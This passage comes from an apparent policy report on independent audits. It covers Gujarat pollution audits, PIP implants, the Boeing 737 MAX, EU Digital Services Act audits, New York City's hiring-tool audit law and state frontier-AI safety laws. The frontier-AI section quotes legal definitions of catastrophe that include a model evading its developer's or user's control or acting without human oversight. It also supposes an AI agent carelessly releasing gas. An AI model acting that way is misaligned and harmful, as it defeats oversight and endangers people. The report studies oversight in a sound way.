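- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% as just below it (75% to 100% of the limit). The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit and only 19% just below it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

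The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the effect, and capping the highest readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

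The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where a regulator was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

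### Which parts made the difference

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every plant in the new system got all three. The sample was too small to test them one at a time.

The evidence on accuracy pay, which started a year later, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonuses began. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. Re-checks may also improve accuracy by themselves, since auditors under the old system became more accurate after a college had re-checked one of their plants.

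Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee without doing a better job. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. An assigned auditor can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but it is not an experimental result. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

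Under the old system, auditors had to stop auditing a plant after three years and could lose their certification as a penalty, but false reports were still routine. So neither rule was enough while plants chose the auditors and nobody re-measured the pollution.

### PIP: an outside check that missed a fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. In 2012 a British expert group found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other silicone implants.

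PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which PIP chose and paid. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptures.

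The court held that EU law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Liability that takes over a decade to establish and depends on the country gives an auditor little reason to check extra invoices.

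Payment doesn't fully explain this failure. A government inspector who announced every visit and read only the quality manuals would probably have missed the fraud too. Brundage and colleagues, who reviewed financial auditing for their proposals on AI, conclude that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. They recommend either stating that an audit doesn't cover deception or paying for unusually deep access. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Similarly, an auditor of the ranking tool could copy it from the supermarket chain's live system without telling the developer which day.

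### The Boeing 737 MAX: inside checkers who could not speak freely

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees who did this work.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

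A more detailed report, published by the House of Representatives' transport committee in 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of this, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure.

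Unlike TÜV Rheinland, people at Boeing had looked at the evidence they needed. An internal check can therefore fail even when expert checkers have full access, if their careers depend on the company and the regulator no longer understands enough to ask the right questions. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could represent it and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

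Both cases are famous because the checks failed, so they are not evidence of how often such checks fail. Notified bodies and delegated engineers have also approved many products that work safely.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines self-assessment with an outside audit. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess their own "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Under Article 37, they must also pay for an independent audit every year. The fee can't depend on the result, and an auditor can serve the same company for at most ten years in a row.

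These audits are closer to AI audits than pollution measurements are, because they cover algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and because the law leaves much of compliance undefined. They will soon cover a chatbot too. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

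Most of the published counts come from KPMG, which performs some of the audits itself. They appear in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and in two articles in its journal *Compact*, *From regulation to reality* and *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

| | First cycle (2024) | Second cycle (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 19 | 23 |
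| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
| Positive overall, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall conclusion | 0 | 2 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In KPMG's later analysis, 84% of first-cycle audits were negative, which would mean 16 audits rather than 18. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their second-cycle audits by December 2025. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the third cycle was still incomplete on 1 December 2026.

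The overall results make the auditors look strict, but they were strictest where the criterion was clearest. In the second cycle, 43% of the audits were negative about whether platforms promptly told people what had happened to content they had reported, while only 5% were negative about whether platforms had properly identified their systemic risks. An auditor can check the date on a notification, but has no similar test for whether a company has overlooked a danger to democracy.

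The auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on some of the most important duties. In the first cycle, they reached none on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks for four platforms (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok). In the second, the share was 17–18% in KPMG's charts, or about four platforms again. The Commission was usually investigating the platform at the time, and the auditors argued that it might have evidence they hadn't seen. For Facebook, this left 14 provisions without a conclusion in the first cycle.

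Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to hold back in many such cases, and these three firms did 17 of the first 19 audits. Yet the European Commission's rules for the audits give auditors a special role in assessing compliance "early on". If an auditor stops when an investigation begins, its evidence is missing when it would be most useful. AliExpress, for instance, later received a €550 million fine over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

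### What happened to the critical auditor

FTI Consulting ignored the industry's advice when it audited X during an investigation. It was the only auditor in the first cycle to give negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties. It found, among other gaps, that X had treated its policy of limiting the reach of borderline posts only as a safeguard, without considering that leaving the posts up might create risks.

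X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO. According to Albert, BDO did not issue conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG counted no negative conclusions for X on any individual duty that year. Some of the apparent improvement between the two cycles may therefore reflect the change of auditor rather than changes in the platforms.

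Some companies keep a critical auditor. Of the 19 that had published two audits, only X and AliExpress switched auditors. Pornhub kept FTI, which in 2026 rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Pornhub still refused to introduce age verification across its site. An auditor can honestly criticize its client and still change nothing if no regulator acts.

### How deep the audits went

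Holznagel (2025) read most of the first 19 reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the wording of each legal duty as the audit criterion and added the company's own definitions of vague words such as "promptly" where they existed. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel objects that the auditor then checks whether Facebook complies with Facebook's own reading of the law.

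The tests also seem to have been shallow. EY described testing Facebook's duty to confirm receipt of a complaint by inspecting a submission and checking that Facebook had sent a confirmation. Several auditors said they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. FTI did better in places, such as using readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language.

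Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on advertising, children and recommendations. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, which mostly verify that a control exists and works when it is checked. These methods are better suited to financial records than to an algorithm that responds differently to each user. An auditor that relies on a platform's own explanations may also repeat its mistakes. In one study cited in the paper, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos, though these accounts had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues propose using automated accounts that imitate users, including children, and recording what the platform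 shows them.

The reports do have some value because they disclose facts the public can debate. They revealed, for example, that Facebook starts temporarily blocking people who post illegal content only after seven violations in a year, a threshold Holznagel considers lenient.

### Which remedies carry over to AI

| Remedy | Evidence | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Part of the successful Gujarat package | Good where there are enough competent auditors |
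| Pooled fees | Part of the same package | Good, but only if the company doesn't choose the auditor |
| Rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | Weak by itself, since the company can choose a more lenient successor |
| Re-audits | Part of the Gujarat package, with some sign of a separate effect | Good for repeatable tests, harder for judgements |
| Auditor liability | Courts disagreed over PIP; fear of liability may have kept DSA auditors silent | Useful against invented results or ignored warnings |
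| Public auditors | French inspectors exposed PIP, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS | Best for the gravest risks, if the public body has enough experts |

The biggest obstacle to copying Gujarat is that its auditors measured pollution against a fixed limit. If an auditor and a college took very different readings from the same chimney, one of them had probably made a mistake or lied. Some AI tests can be checked in the same way. A second auditor could rerun the employment-gap test on the ranking tool with the same 2,000 applications and expect nearly the same result. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether the remaining risk to carers is acceptable, and a re-check would not show which was right.

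Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore be a mistake for judgements of that kind, because it would reward them for guessing what the re-checker thinks. An auditor who noticed a new harm might lose money by reporting it. Random assignment and pooled fees avoid this problem because they remove the auditor's reason to please the company without requiring anyone to know the correct answer.

Assigning auditors at random requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues describe the market for testing the most advanced AI models as a small number of specialised organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. With so few, a regulator should choose a suitable auditor itself and appoint it for several years, since Duflo and colleagues point out that having a new auditor learn a complicated client's affairs every year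 would be wasteful. The company should need the regulator's consent to dismiss the auditor during that term. Under this rule, X could still have disputed FTI's findings, but it could not have replaced FTI on its own.

Liability needs more careful limits, because auditors who can lose a lawsuit over any wrong opinion will give fewer opinions. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established good practice, along with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from those who don't. The Commission could fix part of the DSA's problem sooner by stating that auditors must reach a conclusion from the evidence they have, even during an investigation.

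For hiring tools, a regulator could charge every developer a set fee, assign auditors from an approved list, and rerun one in five of the auditors' numerical tests without warning. For questions of judgement, it could have a second auditor review a sample of the reports, and publish any disagreements with both auditors' reasons. This would cost more than letting developers choose their own auditors, but the cheap audits in Gujarat were of very little use.

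## How New York City's audit law for hiring tools has worked

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of hiring software. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, but it lacks most of the safeguards that worked in Gujarat. Each employer chooses its own auditor, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to re-check the results. Few employers seem to have published an audit.

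### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires an employer or employment agency to post the summary of its yearly bias audit on the careers section of its website, with the date it began using the tool. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page meets this requirement. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process "if available", but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

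An auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law has no pass mark, and an employer whose tool gets a bad result doesn't have to fix it or stop using it. Suppose an auditor finds that the supermarket chain's ranking tool selects women at half the rate of men. If the chain publishes the ratio of 0.5 and keeps using the tool unchanged, it has complied with Local Law 144, though the women could still sue under discrimination law.

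The law places no duties on vendors, even though they usually build the tools and hold the training data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the city left vendors out mainly because few are based in New York, where it has jurisdiction.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this phrase to three situations:

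- The employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or similar output.
- It gives that output more weight than any other single criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

Suppose the supermarket chain weights the tool's score at 40%, the recruiter's reading of the CV at 30% and the applicant's available hours at 30%. The chain needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. A rival that uses the same tool but weights the score and the CV at 40% each and the hours at 20% doesn't need one, even though the score counts for as much as it does at the chain.

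Recruiters may also not follow the official weights. If the rival's recruiters read only the CVs at the top of the list, the score alone has eliminated everybody else, and the law should apply. But only the rival knows how its recruiters work, and applicants have no formal way to challenge its decision that the law doesn't apply.

The rules also cover a tool only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs and their weights. Groves and colleagues point out that this exempts a formula with weights set by hand, even if somebody chose the weights in order to discriminate. Software that looks for people to invite to apply also appears to be exempt, because a "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific job.

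Groves and colleagues say industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The city's notice of the final rules gives this some support. Employers, law firms, software developers and campaign groups all commented on the first draft, and the city then changed the definition "to ensure greater focus". After a second round of comments, however, it widened a different part of the definition, which covers the computing techniques that count. The notice doesn't record who asked for which change, and the words "substantially assist or replace" were already in the 2021 law.

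Under the EU's AI Act, coverage depends mostly on a tool's purpose. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar approach for New York, which would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. They acknowledge that employers would lose an incentive to rely less on software. But an outsider could then tell from the product itself whether an employer needed an audit.

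### 18 audit reports from 391 employers

To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
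|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer might have had no public report for several reasons. It might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or might still have been looking for an auditor. It might have had a report but withheld it, or posted it where the students didn't look. Employers without a public notice might have emailed one to applicants, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply for any jobs.

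Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has no published report and outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law, because they don't know whether the law covers it. If the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, 18 reports would mean that 90% had published one. If it covered 200, the figure would be 9%. The law may not cover all 18 employers that published, since an employer may publish an audit it doesn't need. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

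The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audit reports. The replies do not show how many of the 23 were right to rely on the definition.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses, and it dates from the law's first few months. But published audits were still rare in late 2024. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported about 25 companies with audits by September, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500 by November.

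### What the auditors could examine

The rules specify the calculations for a bias audit, but Cen and Alur note that the auditor must work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If the ranking tool put equal numbers of men and women in the top 200 but recruiters called the men first, an audit of the tool alone would not detect the unequal treatment.

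Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. An employer that rents its software often can't provide the training data or the code because it has never had them. The law gives the auditor no right to demand them from the vendor. In most of the interviews, auditors called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they still had to address to satisfy their clients.

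The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues identify four kinds of auditor role, each with its own functions and services. The city's rules prohibit certain conflicts of interest but don't require auditors to hold any qualification or accreditation, so two employers can buy a "bias audit" from firms with quite different ideas of what an auditor does.

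Some auditors with published reports declined to take part in the study, and those who took part may benefit from laws that require more auditing. Their complaint about access is still credible, because the rules give them little right to demand it.

### Relying on publicity

In theory, the law didn't need to set a pass mark for audits, because applicants would read them and avoid employers with biased tools, and embarrassed employers would demand better software from vendors. This depends on applicants finding and understanding the audits.

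The Cornell students often ran out of time. On average, they clicked through 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit report. Employers put these documents in website footers, in FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity statements. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also couldn't compare the tool with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish their recruiters' selection rates.

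The legal risk of publishing audit results mostly gave employers a reason not to publish them. A low impact ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result might reasonably choose to risk the fine, especially if it doesn't expect to be caught.

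Some evidence suggests that employers acted this way. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues about clients that had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

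A central register would make audits easier to find but wouldn't make employers submit the bad ones. A better register would also require every employer that uses a scoring tool to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Inspectors could then check these explanations, which employers don't currently have to write.

### The agency that was supposed to enforce it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly polices matters such as misleading sales practices, enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had not received many complaints.

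In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

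Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published audits. The department's review therefore couldn't detect the most basic violation, which is using a covered tool without publishing an audit. The department took the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it didn't use either.

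The state's auditors then tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because few applicants know enough to complain, and complaints sent to the wrong office don't appear in the department's figures. The second is more convincing, though using the workbook would have required few resources.

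The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check that audits are up to date, consult the technology office, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, look systematically for unreported violations, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

Sources differ on whether the department had the power to do more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, since nothing in the law makes enforcement depend on a complaint.

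### What changed in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, that it has a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

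This weakens the department's excuse about resources. Levine can also issue subpoenas, which could reveal how recruiters really use a score. However, law firms that predict tougher enforcement have a financial interest in doing so, because they sell advice. Even with a larger staff, the department can't make an employer publish an audit if its tool falls outside the law's definition.

The duties have changed less. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described the same audit, publication and notice requirements in August. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

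### Do independent audits work?

Groves and colleagues conclude that Local Law 144 failed to create an effective auditing regime. Somebody who opposes compulsory audits could cite this as evidence that outside review of AI doesn't work. The obvious reply is that New York barely required any. The law failed for several reasons, and fixing one would have left the others:

| Cause | If the city fixed only this |
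|---|---|
| **Scope:** employers decide whether the law covers them | More employers would need audits, but those that ignored the law would seldom be caught |
| **Enforcement:** the department waited for complaints | Employers could still avoid an audit by giving the score less weight |
| **Audit content:** auditors lack access and standards | The few published audits would be better |
| **Publicity:** a bad result has no direct consequence | A pass mark would give employers with biased tools another reason to claim exemption |

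The reply is mostly right, because New York tested a much weaker arrangement than Gujarat's. A plant in Gujarat couldn't avoid an audit by describing its chimney differently, and the regulator sometimes closed the worst polluters. New York employers could often choose whether to be audited, and they could lawfully ignore the result.

But neither the narrow definition nor evasion can explain poor work at companies that did commission audits. The 32 companies in the Comptroller's review had all commissioned and published audits, and the state's auditors still found at least 17 potential violations. Gerchick and colleagues found arithmetic errors and an audit based on random scores. The likelier explanation is that the employer picked the auditor and nobody competent checked the result, as under Gujarat's old system. New York is therefore good evidence against this kind of audit, but it is little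 evidence about audits where the auditor is assigned and the work is re-checked.

It is also unclear whether the law reduced discrimination. Some employers stopped using the tools in New York, which might have helped or hurt applicants, depending on whether the software was more biased than the recruiters who replaced it. Nobody can tell which from the published audits, because they don't cover human decisions.

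Connecticut has drawn on New York's law for its own rules, which start in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, employers there will have to give applicants and employees written notice but won't need a bias audit. But courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination lawsuits. This gives employers a reason to test their tools and show the results, while employers in New York had a reason to hide theirs.

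## Auditing the developers of frontier models

New York City's audits cover software that ranks people for jobs. A newer group of American laws is meant to prevent rare disasters and covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California passed the first in September 2025, New York settled the final text of its own in 2026, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with the only one of the three that requires an outside audit.

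### The company writes its own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then adds, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company decides what the framework says about each topic, so it can set its thresholds high or low. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists almost the same topics.

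The company reviews its framework every year. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to involve any.

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few sales therefore has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but does not need a framework. A model trained with less computing power is outside the definition, however capable it is. The number of capable models outside the definition will grow as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

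The start dates below for New York and Illinois come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) and *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
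| **Time to report a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes |

These laws make voluntary promises enforceable, because a company that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, can face a penalty. But violations are hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, predicts that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, and employees may well know when a company skips a test, but they would have to risk their careers to report something that an auditor could find by asking for the test results.

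### What counts as a catastrophe

The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
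- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version of SB 53 with a higher threshold, which covered only risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

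Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot gave 60 people fatal medical advice in separate conversations, more than 50 people would have died, but not in a single incident, and bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. An AI agent that carelessly released gas from a chemical plant would be a closer case, since the list includes murder but not negligence. Discrimination against a million job applicants would not count at all.

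A narrow definition keeps the duties manageable, and other laws deal with discrimination and unsafe products. But the narrow definition also limits what a company has to report. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, is a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or injury. A state might therefore not learn of a theft, or begin investigating it, until someone had used the stolen model to hurt people.

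### What Illinois requires of the auditor

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

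The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's transparency section and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which names the people who did the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest, methods and the kinds of evidence they saw.

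**Independence.** Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one next year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It has none of the main protections from the Gujarat experiment, such as random assignment of auditors, pooled fees or re-checks.

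**Competence.** An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists. An auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although frontier AI has few accepted standards of its own.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models, so an auditor who wants either would have to argue that it counts as access to "materials". The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for a document about weapons, but if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would struggle to keep evidence that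 a second auditor could check.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow.

If the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency asks for the report, the developer may redact that copy too. This is the Act's most surprising weakness, because the Act already exempts audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the state could have received the full text without making it public. The audited company initially decides which findings the enforcer can read. The attorney general could probably obtain the rest in a lawsuit, but would need some reason to sue.

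**Penalties.** The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a yearly statement of its owners and contacts, or for not correcting a false one. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, such as those for skipping the audit, and injured people can't sue under the Act. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.005% for one with revenues of $20 billion. The Act has no penalty for a careless auditor. An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, so most of the pressure on developers would have to come from publicity, customers and investors.

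### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has a framework that covers the required topics and whether the company follows it. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose two companies test how often their models enable untrained people to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Company A's framework forbids release if more than 60% succeed, while company B's forbids it if more than 20% do. In both tests 40% succeed, and both companies release their models. The auditor would report that A complied and B did not, although the models are equally dangerous. Only B could face a penalty, which it could avoid next year by raising its threshold to 60% and publishing a justification.

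A compliance audit therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. It has the same flaw as the audit that tested Facebook against the company's own reading of the law. The auditor has one indirect way to challenge a weak framework, because the section it audits also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If company A announced that its threshold made the danger negligible, but its own scientists had written the opposite, the auditor could report the contradiction. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith.

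There is a decent case for auditing compliance first. An auditor can usually establish whether a company ran a promised test, and readers can act on the answer. By contrast, two honest auditors might reach opposite opinions on whether a framework is adequate, because experts still disagree about which thresholds are safe. It would also be a serious finding if a company had secretly ignored its own safety rules. However, it would be a mistake to advertise a clean compliance report as evidence that the models are safe.

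Some developers accept a broader review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a proposal that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2026. Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would examine the company's models and its unredacted risk report, then publish a review. The evaluator would judge the quality of the analysis, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the company had estimated the risk correctly. This would address both main weaknesses of the Illinois audit. Evaluators could also receive government or pooled funding, which would make them less dependent on any one developer.

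### California regulates the auditors instead

California has no equivalent audit duty. By July 2026, according to the same committee, the state had not enacted any of its many proposals for mandatory independent AI audits. A version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but the legislature removed this requirement. An earlier version of New York's bill also included an audit requirement.

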